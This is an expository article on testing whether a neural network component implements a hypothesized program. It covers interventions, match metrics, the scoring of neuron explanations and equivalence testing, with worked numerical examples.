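# When a close match shows that a neural network component implements a function

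## What is claimed when a component is said to compute a function

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to explain how a neural network works by studying its internal parts. They often claim that a component, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, computes a function that a person can write down. To support such a claim, they propose an explicit procedure, the hypothesized program, and show that the program and the component behave alike on some body of text.

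Proposing a function that a component might compute has become cheap. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, had one language model write short Python programs for the attention heads of several others, at a total cost of about $150. A set of fewer than 1,000 of these programs reproduced the heads' attention patterns with a median overlap of up to 70%. Deciding what a good match supports is harder. It depends on what the researcher means by "computes", which can refer to at least four claims that need different evidence.

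### Attention heads, and a head called H

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which successive layers then revise. The model's activations are the numbers it computes internally for a given input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, attention heads are the parts that move information from one token's position to another's.

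For the token at position i, a head compares a query vector for i with a key vector for every token j that it can draw on (in most language models, the tokens up to and including i). A function called softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights aᵢⱼ, which are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a value vector vⱼ for each token, which is the content it would copy from there. Its output at position i is the weighted sum

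oᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

and the network adds this, after a further linear map, to what it already holds at position i.

Suppose that, on a typical input, an attention head H puts 95% of its attention on the first token and 5% on a later, informative token, such as the name of the person the sentence is about. A researcher looks at the attention weights and proposes program P, which puts all attention on the first token. Judged by attention weight, P is 95% right.

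Real heads often look like this. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 405B goes to the marker that opens the text. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. Hayes and colleagues could fit a substantial fraction of GPT-2's heads with programs that attend mainly to the first token, though they warn that this coarse category may mask significant differences in behavior on other tokens.

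Those differences can matter because sinks tend to have small value vectors. Across five open-weight models, *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports a first-token value vector 3 to 10 times shorter than a typical one in the same head. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that H's first token has a value vector of length 1 and the informative token has one of length 10. With 95% of the attention, the first token contributes a vector of length 0.95 to the output, and with 5%, the informative token contributes one of length 0.5. If the two value vectors are at right angles, H's output has length 1.07. P's output is the first token's value vector, which differs from H's output by a vector of length 0.50, nearly half the length of H's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the sink's value vector as approximately zero.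 Under that approximation, H's output comes entirely from the informative token, and the 95% of attention on the first token only makes that output smaller.

If a model starts every text with the same marker and lets tokens draw only on earlier ones, the first value vector is the same for every text. P's output is therefore constant. With H's weights fixed at 95 and 5, all the variation in H's output between texts comes from the 5%.

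### Interventions and how to score them

Whether the missing part matters depends on what later layers do with it, which researchers cannot determine by observing H alone. They therefore change an activation in the middle of the computation and measure the effect on the output. The simplest such intervention is ablation, which replaces a component's contribution with something else. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) compares three forms. Zero ablation uses zeros as the replacement, mean ablation uses the component's average activation over a dataset, and resampling ablation uses its activation on another, randomly chosen input.

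The choice of ablation matters. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that zero is an arbitrary value that can push the network well outside its usual range of activations, whereas mean and resampling ablation delete only the information that varies across the dataset. For H, zero ablation would remove both the name and the constant first-token vector. The other two methods would keep the constant vector, but mean ablation would replace the name with an average over names, and resampling would replace it with the name from another sentence. These two methods can also give different results because, as *The Hydra Effect* (2023) notes, mean ablation inserts the average activation, while resampling averages the effects of many separate insertions.

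Activation patching is more targeted. The researcher runs the network on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and copies an activation from one run into the other. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), the direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying from the France run into the Italy run tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore "Paris", while copying the other way tests whether "Paris" depended on it. Researchers use the same tools to isolate circuits, subnetworks that they claim carry out a particular task.

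Researchers commonly measure the change in output with logit difference or KL divergence. A language model gives every possible next token a number, called its logit, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends this measure because most patching effects add up roughly linearly in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. KL divergence compares the whole probability distribution before and after the intervention, and is zero only if the two are identical.

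These measurements come from a sample of inputs, so interpreting them requires statistics. A null hypothesis is the assumption that a test tries to reject, most often that there is no difference or no effect. A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, and a high p-value does not show that two things are the same. A confidence interval is a range computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. A wide interval means that the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

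### Four claims

"H computes P" may mean any of the following:

1. Correlation: H's activity correlates with P's output.
2. Prediction: P predicts H's activity on inputs that played no part in choosing P.
3. Replacement: P can stand in for H without changing the network's behavior.
4. Algorithm: H reaches its output by the steps that P specifies.

Researchers usually intend each claim to include the ones above it, and in that sense the claims grow in strength.

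A claim of correlation is easy to test and easy to satisfy. It is refuted if the association is no stronger than chance would produce. But correlation establishes little, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) shows with the example of refusal, when a chatbot declines a request. If a layer's activations correlate with refusal, an observer can decode refusal from them. That doesn't show that the layer computes refusal, because earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this mistake, inferring what a network computes from what an observer can decode, as one of four basic ways in which interpretability findings fail.

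Predictions need to be tested on new inputs. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan that happens to show why. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. The rule "return the input" fits all five results, but input 6 gives 126. The computer is computing (n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n, and the product is zero for the first five inputs.

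A prediction claim is therefore refuted if the miss rate on new inputs exceeds the tolerance that the researcher stated. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, define this exactly for programs that work on discrete values. The researcher translates the component's input into the program's vocabulary and runs the program. The result must equal the component's output, translated in the same way, on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs from a stated distribution. They call this component equivalence. Both ε and the distribution are part of the claim, and a program that passes on simple stories may well fail on legal contracts.

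The replacement claim is about cause and effect, so even perfect prediction, which is only observation, does not establish it. Palumbo and colleagues test it with a separate condition called component replaceability. The researcher translates the program's output back into activations, inserts it into the network, and checks whether the network's final output stays the same on at least 1 − ε of inputs. If it does not, the claim is refuted. Hayes and colleagues ran a looser version, replacing learned attention patterns with ones written by programs. When they did this for a quarter of the heads, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by an average of as little as 16%.

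A program can predict a component's behavior accurately without being able to replace it, and vice versa. P gets 95% of H's attention weights right, but if later layers rely on the name that arrives through the other 5%, replacing H with P will make the model fail the task. Other components hardly matter to the output. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) cites studies in which researchers removed many heads and layers from transformers with little loss. Almost any program could replace a component like that, so a successful replacement is weak evidence for any particular program.

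### Same function, different algorithm

None of this distinguishes two programs that always give the same output. To sort the list 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort goes from left to right and moves each number back to its place among those before it, which gives 2, 4, 3, 1, then 2, 3, 4, 1, then 1, 2, 3, 4. Merge sort splits the list in half, sorts the halves into 2, 4 and 1, 3, and then merges them by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front numbers. Both procedures produce the same final list for every input, so comparing final lists cannot tell them apart, even though merge sort passes through 2, 4, 1, 3 here and insertion sort does not. LibreTexts' *Algorithms from Artifacts* also uses sorting as its example, and notes that describing the available methods takes hundreds of pages and that, in principle, infinitely many algorithms compute any given mapping.

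Cognitive scientists faced this problem when they began to model the mind as a computer. Pylyshyn's *What is Cognitive Science?* calls a theory "weakly equivalent" to its subject if it accounts only for input-output behavior. A theory that also claims to give the algorithm behind the behavior claims to be "strongly equivalent". Buller defines the stronger relation for two procedures. They must agree on inputs and outputs, each intermediate state of one must have exactly one counterpart in the other, and whenever the first procedure moves from one state to the next, the second must move between the counterparts. By this standard, Flanagan's formula differs from a version that ends in "+ (2n − n)" instead of "+ n", although the two always give the same output. Flanagan thought it too strict to make an explanation choose between them. Buller replies that they are incompatible hypotheses about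 which states the machine goes through. That seems right if the claim is about mechanism, but someone who only wants to predict the output can side with Flanagan.

The vision scientist David Marr made a similar distinction between levels of explanation. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, he describes a cash register at three levels: computation (it adds, because addition is the right way to combine prices), representation and algorithm (it uses Arabic numerals and carries digits from right to left), and hardware. Prediction and replacement tests that cover only a component's inputs and outputs bear on the computational level. The algorithm claim belongs to the second level, and refuting it requires evidence about intermediate states.

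Psychologists mostly had to get that evidence indirectly. Pylyshyn describes an experiment by Saul Sternberg in which people memorized a short list and then judged whether a given item was on it. Their response time grew by a constant amount for each item on the list, which suggests that they searched it one item at a time. It grew just as fast when the item was present as when it was absent, which suggests that the search continues to the end even after finding a match. Timing is little help with a standard transformer, which performs the same operations on any two texts of equal length, but researchers can inspect and change its intermediate activations. If the transformer uses merge sort, they should be able to recover the sorted halves from the activations, and altering one half should change the final list just as it would in merge sort. Errors can also help identify the algorithm because,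 as Marr observes, different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits.

The steps of a multi-step program must also work in sequence. Palumbo and colleagues therefore test each step on its own and the whole sequence up to that step, because small errors can compound. If each of ten steps fails on 5% of inputs, the full sequence can fail on as many as 50%.

The algorithm claim is hard to pin down because whether a program and a component take "the same steps" depends on how finely one divides them. Neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Earlier analyses of networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, disagreed about what the networks do. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds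 a single, more abstract procedure that unifies circuits which behave differently. To make the algorithm claim definite enough to refute, a researcher has to name the intermediate states on which program and component must agree.

For H, the natural alternative to P is a program with a condition. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that fires sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the opening marker. The marker's value vector is the smallest and the apostrophe's is the largest. They call the head an "if-else" statement, and if P were proposed for that head, it would contain only the "else" branch.

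## Measures of match and what each one ignores

Every match metric reduces many differences between a program and a component to one number, so it ignores some of them. Which ones it ignores depends on the formula and on what researchers compare. They can compare the program's output with the component's activity, such as its activations or attention weights, or they can replace the component's output with the program's and compare the network's final answers before and after.

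### Correlation and agreement

Suppose that a neuron's activations on five inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Call these values a, the program's predictions p, and the two means ā and p̄. For neurons, the usual metric is the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

The Pearson correlation, r, subtracts the mean from each set of values and divides by its standard deviation, so r stays the same if you add a constant to every prediction or multiply them all by the same positive number. For example, if a component's actual values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a program that predicts 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 gets every value wrong but has a correlation of exactly 1.

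Two sets of readings correlate perfectly if they fall on any rising straight line, but they agree perfectly only if they fall on the line of equality, where both readings are the same. In a classic example from medicine, *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement* (Bland and Altman, 1986) compared two devices that measure how fast a person can breathe out. Their readings had a correlation of 0.94, with a p-value below 0.001. That p-value tests the null hypothesis that the readings have no linear relation, which would be very surprising for two devices built to measure the same thing. Bland also discusses a study of 40 kidneys in which volumes measured by ultrasound and by magnetic resonance imaging differed by about 25% on average, a difference that a correlation coefficient would not have revealed.

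Lin proposed a measure of closeness to the line of equality in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility* (1989). With s for standard deviations, the formula in NCSS's *Lin's Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, a software manual, is:

concordance = 2r·sₐ·sₚ / [(ā − p̄)² + sₐ² + sₚ²]

A shift in the predictions enlarges the first term of the denominator, and a change of scale makes the two standard deviations unequal. If r is positive, either change makes the score lower than r.

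Explained variance compares the program's squared errors with those of a constant guess at the mean:

explained variance = 1 − Σ(a − p)² / Σ(a − ā)²

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a program that always outputs the neuron's mean, and negative for a program that does worse than that. Some software subtracts the average error first, and that version ignores constant shifts in the predictions. Both versions add up squared errors, so they do not show whether the total comes from many small errors or a few large ones.

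Cosine similarity is Σap / √(Σa² · Σp²). It ignores a change of scale but not a shift, and it can be misleadingly high when activations are far from zero. For example, if a neuron's activations are 10, 11 and 12 and the program predicts 12, 11 and 10, the cosine is 0.99 although the correlation is −1. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that cosine did well in most of their tests, but they had reservations about it because it is sensitive to the average activation.

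The metrics rank four simple programs for the neuron with activations 1 to 5 very differently:

| Predictions | Correlation | Cosine | Concordance | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 (double and add 1) | 1 | 0.998 | 0.31 | −8 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 (add 2) | 1 | 0.986 | 0.50 | −1 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 (swap neighbors) | 0.80 | 0.964 | 0.80 | 0.6 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 (always the mean) | undefined | 0.905 | 0 | 0 |

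The program that swaps neighbors comes closest to the neuron's actual values, but the two programs above it have a higher correlation and cosine. By explained variance, those two are worse than a program that ignores its input. That ranking is fair only if the researcher meant to predict the activations themselves, rather than just how they rise and fall.

### Overlap between attention patterns

An attention head's activity is a matrix of weights, with one row for each position. Hayes and colleagues scored their attention programs by intersection-over-union, or overlap, which divides the sum of the smaller weights by the sum of the larger ones:

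overlap = Σ min(aᵢⱼ, âᵢⱼ) / Σ max(aᵢⱼ, âᵢⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the head's weight and âᵢⱼ is the program's. H puts 95% of its weight on the first token and 5% on the name, while P puts 100% on the first token. The minimum and maximum are 0.95 and 1 for the first token, and 0 and 0.05 for the name, so the overlap is 0.95/1.05, or about 0.90.

Because the weights in each row sum to one, a row's score depends only on the share of attention that the program puts in the wrong place. If that share is d, the overlap is (1 − d)/(1 + d). It makes no difference which token wrongly receives the attention, or what content the head would copy from there. Suppose that the first token and a line break have value vectors of zero, and that the name and a comma have value vectors of length 10. The patterns below then have these scores and outputs:

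| Attention pattern | Overlap with H | Output |
|---|---|---|
| H: 95% first token, 5% name | 1 | name's vector, length 0.5 |
| P: 100% first token | 0.90 | zero |
| 95% first token, 5% comma | 0.90 | comma's vector, length 0.5 |
| 90% first token, 10% name | 0.90 | name's vector, length 1 |
| 95% line break, 5% name | 0.03 | name's vector, length 0.5 |

Three programs tie at 0.90, though one outputs nothing, one copies the wrong token, and one copies the right token at double strength. The program with an overlap of 0.03 reproduces H's output exactly. Because P's output never varies, its explained variance on H's output cannot be above zero.

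A score of 0.90 can also come from a program that is exactly right at most positions. Suppose a different head puts all its attention on the first token at 95 positions out of 100 and all of it on a name at the other five. P is exactly right at the 95 positions and completely wrong at the five. Over the whole matrix, the minima sum to 95 and the maxima to 95 + 5 × 2 = 105, which again gives 0.90. If the head does something useful only at those five positions, the score comes almost entirely from easy cases.

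The same thing happens with yes-or-no predictions. If a neuron is active on one token in a thousand, a program that always answers "inactive" is right 99.9% of the time.

### Metrics on the network's output

A researcher can replace H with P and compare the network's predictions before and after. The simplest metric is exact-answer agreement, the share of inputs on which the most likely next token stays the same. It ignores confidence, so an input still counts as a match if the probability of that token falls from 99% to 51%.

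KL divergence does register that drop. With p(t) for the original probability of token t and q(t) for the new one, it is:

KL = Σₜ p(t) · ln[p(t)/q(t)]

If one other token takes up the lost probability, the fall from 99% to 51% gives a KL divergence of 0.62. But the formula weights each token by its original probability, so it barely rises when a very unlikely token becomes much more likely. If a token's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred while all the others shrink in proportion, the KL divergence is only 0.01. This is a serious gap for a researcher who worries about rare harmful answers. Swapping p and q in the formula raises the figure to 0.08, but neither version shows whether the change made the network better or worse.

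The logit difference depends on only two tokens. Suppose the replacement changes the logits for "Paris", "Rome" and "Berlin" from 10, 7 and 4 to 5, 2 and 8. The difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is still 3, but the network now answers "Berlin".

In patching experiments, researchers often rescale the logit difference to show how much of the original behavior an intervention restores. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes this as

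recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

where g is the logit difference in the patched run, in the run to be repaired, and in the run that supplies the activation. Asiaee then limits the result to the range from 0 to 1, which makes the statistics easier but removes information. A patch that overshoots the original value by a factor of two scores the same as one that restores it exactly, and a patch that makes things worse scores the same as one with no effect.

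A language model's loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability it gives the correct token, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. Both depend only on the correct token's probability. They compare the network with the text rather than with its original predictions, so errors in opposite directions can cancel. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, and that the original network gives the correct one a probability of 20% on one text and 80% on another. After the replacement, these probabilities are 80% and 20%. Perplexity is 2.5 both times, even though the network's answer has changed on both texts and the KL divergence is 0.83 on each.

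To prevent this, a researcher can average the absolute value of the change on each input. KL divergence needs no such step because it is never negative. The average signed change is still useful for checking whether the replacement makes the network worse overall.

### When the two kinds of metric disagree

A program can closely match a component's activity and still change the network's answers a lot when it replaces the component, as with H and P if later layers need the name. This can happen even with a strict metric like explained variance, because it treats all directions in a vector alike. Suppose 99% of the variance in a component's output lies in one direction and 1% in another, and only the second direction affects the answer. A program that gets the first direction right and replaces the second with its mean explains 99% of the variance but removes everything that the rest of the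 network uses.

Conversely, the program that attends to the line break has almost no overlap with H, but replacing H with it would leave every answer unchanged. The choice of output metric also affects the results, and can even change which of two circuits looks better.

### How researchers have scored neuron explanations

Match metrics have been used most on plain-English explanations of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 wrote a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text, and the score was the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual activations. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons had an explanation that scored at least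 0.8.

Bills and colleagues also had a causal test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe in *Automated Interpretability*. The test replaces the neuron's activations with the predicted ones and measures how much the network's output changes, using a symmetric variant of KL divergence. The score is one minus the ratio of that change to the change caused by replacing the activations with their mean. It is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the mean. Because this test took a lot of compute, the team mostly relied on correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable stand-in. In its summary, OpenAI acknowledges that this leaves out what the neuron does in the network. A neuron that activates on periods would get the same explanation whether it signals that the next word needs a capital letter or helps count sentences.

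Later that year, Huang, Geiger and colleagues examined 300 of the explanations that had scored at least 0.8 (*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, 2023). They wrote new sentences containing what each explanation described, and searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of the inputs that fit its explanation (the explanation's precision), and 50% of the inputs that activated the neuron fit the explanation (its recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.56. Among these top-scoring explanations, those with higher correlation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores.

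An explanation with a correlation of 0.8 can be wrong so often in large part because of the test data. Bills and colleagues scored each neuron on ten excerpts, five that activated it most strongly and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds only to "2000", with the explanation "2000 and 2001". The mistake lowers the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in 10,000 contains it, the chance is about 0.05%. *Open source automated interpretability for sparse autoencoder features* (Juang, Paulo and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" could still achieve a high correlation.

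Oikarinen and colleagues tested how far this depends on the sampling. They took correct labels for what activates a neuron and added an equal number of random false ones, which should lower any sensible score. Correlation fell for 99.9% of neurons on evenly sampled data, but for only 60% when half the sample came from the strongest activations. In a second test, they removed half of the correct labels at random. Only five of the 18 metrics they tried passed both tests, including F1, intersection-over-union, and correlation on evenly sampled data. Plain accuracy failed both, because most inputs neither activate the neuron nor fit the explanation. Correlation was also the best metric at ranking correct explanations above wrong ones for neurons whose function was already known. The choice of excerpts, rather than the formula, therefore accounts for at least part of the trouble with the 2023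 scores.

Huang and colleagues found a separate problem when they tested neurons causally. They grouped neurons by concept, such as numbers or places, and selected those whose explanations GPT-4 had scored highest. They then replaced these neurons' activations with those from another prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, the selected neurons had about as much effect as randomly chosen ones. Neurons selected because their activity tracked the relevant words had far more effect. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons selected by activity, because the researchers chose them using the test inputs. It still suggests that activity can help identify neurons with a causal role, even where the scored explanations did not.

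Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found a similar gap in sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a layer's activations into a large set of simpler features. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens that its weights most directly promote. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on the list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of a token on the list. One feature that responded to "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Another had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write about hair. In the two Gemma 2 models they studied, features rarely scored high on both. High input scores were typical of early layers, and high output scores were typical of late ones, so a researcher who looks only at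 what activates a late feature may learn little about how it affects the model's output.

Some recent work, such as *SAEExplainer* (2026), reports the two sides separately. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) ranks tests of a feature's effect on the output as the most rigorous. But correlation remains in use. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in explanation scores to choices in the scoring pipeline, yet still defines its simulation score as a Pearson correlation.

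In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) tested how high a score is possible without any explanation. On 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, GPT-4's predictions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. A rule that predicted 1 for every token in the first five excerpts in each data file and 0 for the rest reached 0.227, because the file lists the most activating excerpts first. This shows how much of the score can come from telling active excerpts from inactive ones, without knowing which token matters. It is not evidence that GPT-4 exploited the file order, which it never saw.

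Most stored examples on Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, are 17 tokens long with the strongest activation in the middle, so always predicting the middle token gives a correlation of 0.732. When Chen cut new excerpts at random positions, the correlation for this rule fell to 0.003. On these excerpts, a commercial scoring model called Jev averaged 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that it used the explanations. Chen found that the level of a score is not very informative by itself. Other studies that Chen cites support this, since they found that features from random networks score close to those from trained ones. Chen did not find that the published rankings of features are wrong.

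### Deriving the metric from the claim

A researcher can choose a metric by asking which differences would make the claim false. The claim "this neuron responds to pets" doesn't specify how large the activation should be, so a metric that ignores scale, such as correlation or F1, is appropriate. The claim "this neuron's activation equals the number of open brackets" is false if every prediction is off by two, so testing it requires explained variance or concordance.

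The right measure for H likewise depends on the claim. If the claim is only that H attends mostly to the first token, an overlap of 0.90 is good support. If the claim is that P describes what H contributes to the network, the researcher should compare output vectors, and P fails that comparison. If the claim is that the network would behave the same with P in H's place, the researcher has to compare the network's predictions with and without P. Exact-answer agreement is enough if only the chosen answer matters, but KL divergence is better if the probabilities matter too.

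The researcher also has to state which cases the claim covers. Asiaee recommends writing any reported score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, since changing either distribution changes the claim. If a head does something unusual at 5% of positions, the researcher could report the score for those positions separately, because the other 95% would dominate an overall average.

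Finally, a score needs a baseline. Chen proposes reporting each explanation's score next to the best score that a rule can reach without using the explanation. P can serve as that rule for H, because it gives the same answer whatever the text is. A program meant to describe how H responds to the text should therefore score higher than P. The program that puts 90% on the first token and 10% on the name only ties with P on overlap, at 0.90. Yet this program finds the right token every time, and if the first token's value vector is zero, its output correlates perfectly with H's. Overlap is therefore the wrong metric for a claim about which token H reads from.

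## Equivalence tests and how they differ from tests of difference

After choosing a metric, a researcher has to decide whether a sample of inputs shows that P is close enough to H. Suppose they replace H with P on 40 prompts and record the change in logit difference on each. The changes average −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.50 (these numbers are invented too). A standard t-test gives a p-value of 0.62, so they report that the replacement made no significant difference.

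That result barely supports P. The t-test's null hypothesis is that the true average change is zero, so the test can produce evidence against equality but never for it. The p-value could be high because P works well, or because 40 prompts are too few to detect a difference. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.12, which is consistent with a sizeable loss or gain. Small samples also make it easier to get the high p-value that the researcher wants. If P really lowered the logit difference by 0.20, a t-test on only five prompts would miss this about nine times out of ten.

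The mistake is common. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and in almost all of them that conclusion rested on a nonsignificant result.

An equivalence test swaps the hypotheses. Its null hypothesis is that the difference is large enough to matter, and the researcher needs evidence to reject it. (Some tests of circuits keep equivalence as the null hypothesis, so a small sample makes the circuit more likely to pass.) Before the test, the researcher chooses a number for "large enough to matter", called the equivalence margin, by asking what size of difference would undermine the claim. We will use a margin of 0.10 in either direction for H.

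### Two one-sided tests

The standard equivalence test is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". Let D be the average change in the sample, s the standard deviation, n the number of prompts and δ the margin. The standard error, SE = s/√n, measures how much D would vary from one sample to the next. The test has four steps:

1. State two null hypotheses about the true average change Δ. The lower one is that P reduces the logit difference by at least the margin (Δ ≤ −δ). The upper one is that P increases it by at least the margin (Δ ≥ δ).
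2. Measure how far D lies from each end of the margin, in standard errors: t_lower = (D + δ)/SE and t_upper = (D − δ)/SE.
3. Reject the lower null hypothesis if t_lower is greater than a critical value t\*, and the upper one if t_upper is less than −t\*. The critical value depends on α, the risk of a false positive that the researcher accepts. If α is 0.05, t\* is the value that a t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds 5% of the time. For large samples, this is about 1.65.
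4. Declare equivalence only after rejecting both null hypotheses.

With 40 prompts, the standard error is 0.079 and t\* is 1.685. The two statistics are 0.06/0.079 = 0.76 and −0.14/0.079 = −1.77. The researcher can therefore rule out an increase of 0.10 but not a decrease of 0.10, and cannot declare equivalence. The two p-values are 0.23 and 0.04. Researchers report the larger p-value as the test's result because equivalence requires both to be below 0.05.

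TOST doesn't need a stricter threshold, even though running several tests usually raises the risk of a false positive. The researcher has to reject both null hypotheses, and at most one of them can be true. Suppose that P lowers the logit difference by 0.10 or more. To declare equivalence by mistake, the researcher has to reject the lower null hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. Having to reject the upper one as well cannot make this mistake more likely.

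Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Berger and Hsu used the idea to analyze drug trials in 1996. In *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014), Berger contrasts it with the more familiar union-intersection test, in which a single rejection is enough. The union-intersection test does need a stricter threshold for each part, because 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false positive. A researcher who has written programs for 100 heads needs no correction to claim that all 100 programs are equivalent to their heads if every program passes its own test, but does need one to report whichever programs pass.

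TOST can also be done by checking whether a confidence interval lies inside the margin. Rejecting the lower null hypothesis requires (D + δ)/SE > t\*, which rearranges to D − t\*·SE > −δ. Rejecting the upper one requires D + t\*·SE < δ. Both conditions hold exactly when the whole interval D ± t\*·SE lies between −δ and δ. This is a 90% confidence interval because t\* cuts off 5% in each tail. The risk of wrongly declaring equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true value can lie beyond only one end of the margin.

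### Origins in drug testing

Equivalence tests come from drug regulation. A company that wants to sell a generic drug has to show that the drug delivers about as much of the active ingredient to the bloodstream as the original does. In the United States, regulators usually require the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of the two drugs' averages to lie between 80% and 125%.

Before TOST became standard, statisticians often used the power approach (Schuirmann, 1987, *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*). They ran an ordinary test of difference. If the result was not significant, they estimated the test's power, the probability of a significant result when there is a real difference of a given size. If the power to detect a difference as large as the margin was at least 80%, they declared the drugs equivalent.

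Schuirmann showed, however, that a result can pass the power approach when it is imprecise and fail when it is more precise. In one example, the margin is 20 units and the drugs differ by 10 units in the sample. If the standard error is 6, the difference is not significant and the estimated power is high enough, so the result passes as equivalent. If the standard error is only 2, the same difference is significant, so the result fails. Under TOST, the first result fails because its 90% interval extends to 20.9, just past the margin, and the second passes because its interval extends only to 13.6.

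The power approach also has a less predictable error rate. Many users assumed that the risk of wrongly declaring equivalence was 5%, because they ran the test of difference at that level. Schuirmann calculated that this risk could reach 6% in a small study and 9.6% in a larger one, and that the maximum approaches 20% as studies grow. An interpretability researcher who supports a nonsignificant change with a power calculation would have the same problem.

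Lakens's guide to TOST for psychologists includes an example from a replication. The original study had found that people who saw organic food made harsher moral judgments. In the replication, average harshness on a seven-point scale was 5.25 for 95 people in the control group and 5.22 for 89 people who saw organic food. With a margin of 0.384 points, the two t statistics were 3.14 and −2.69, and the larger p-value was 0.004. The replication therefore ruled out any effect larger than 0.384 points, which is a stronger result than failing to find the effect.

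### The same result with 40, 400 and 4,000 prompts

Suppose the researcher tests P on more prompts, and the average change stays at −0.04 and the standard deviation at 0.50:

| | 40 prompts | 400 prompts | 4,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.079 | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| p-value, test of difference | 0.62 | 0.11 | below 0.000001 |
| p-value, TOST | 0.23 | 0.008 | below 0.000001 |
| 90% interval | (−0.173, 0.093) | (−0.081, 0.001) | (−0.053, −0.027) |
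| Different from zero? | not shown | not shown | yes |
| Equivalent within 0.10? | not shown | yes | yes |

The test of difference gives a nonsignificant result for both 40 and 400 prompts, but only the larger sample supports P. With 4,000 prompts, the researcher can be confident both that P changes the logit difference and that the average change is well within the margin. These findings don't conflict. P differs from H, so replacing one with the other almost certainly has some effect, and a test with enough prompts will detect it.

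A result can also be significant without establishing equivalence. If the average change over 400 prompts were −0.08, the 90% interval would run from −0.121 to −0.039. P would have an effect, but the researcher couldn't tell whether it was larger than the margin. Showing that would require the entire interval to lie below −0.10. The researcher therefore can't treat a failed equivalence test as evidence of a relevant difference, or a failed test of difference as evidence of equivalence.

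### Power and sample size

With 40 prompts, the researcher had no real chance of showing equivalence. The 90% interval extends 0.133 to either side of the average, so it would not have fit inside a margin of 0.10 even if the average change had been exactly zero. With a standard deviation of 0.50, the researcher would need at least 70 prompts for the interval to fit.

For larger samples, the probability that TOST will show equivalence is approximately

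power = Φ((δ − Δ)/SE − 1.645) + Φ((δ + Δ)/SE − 1.645) − 1

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and a negative result means zero power. If the true change is zero, solving for 80% power gives

n = s²(1.645 + 1.282)²/δ²

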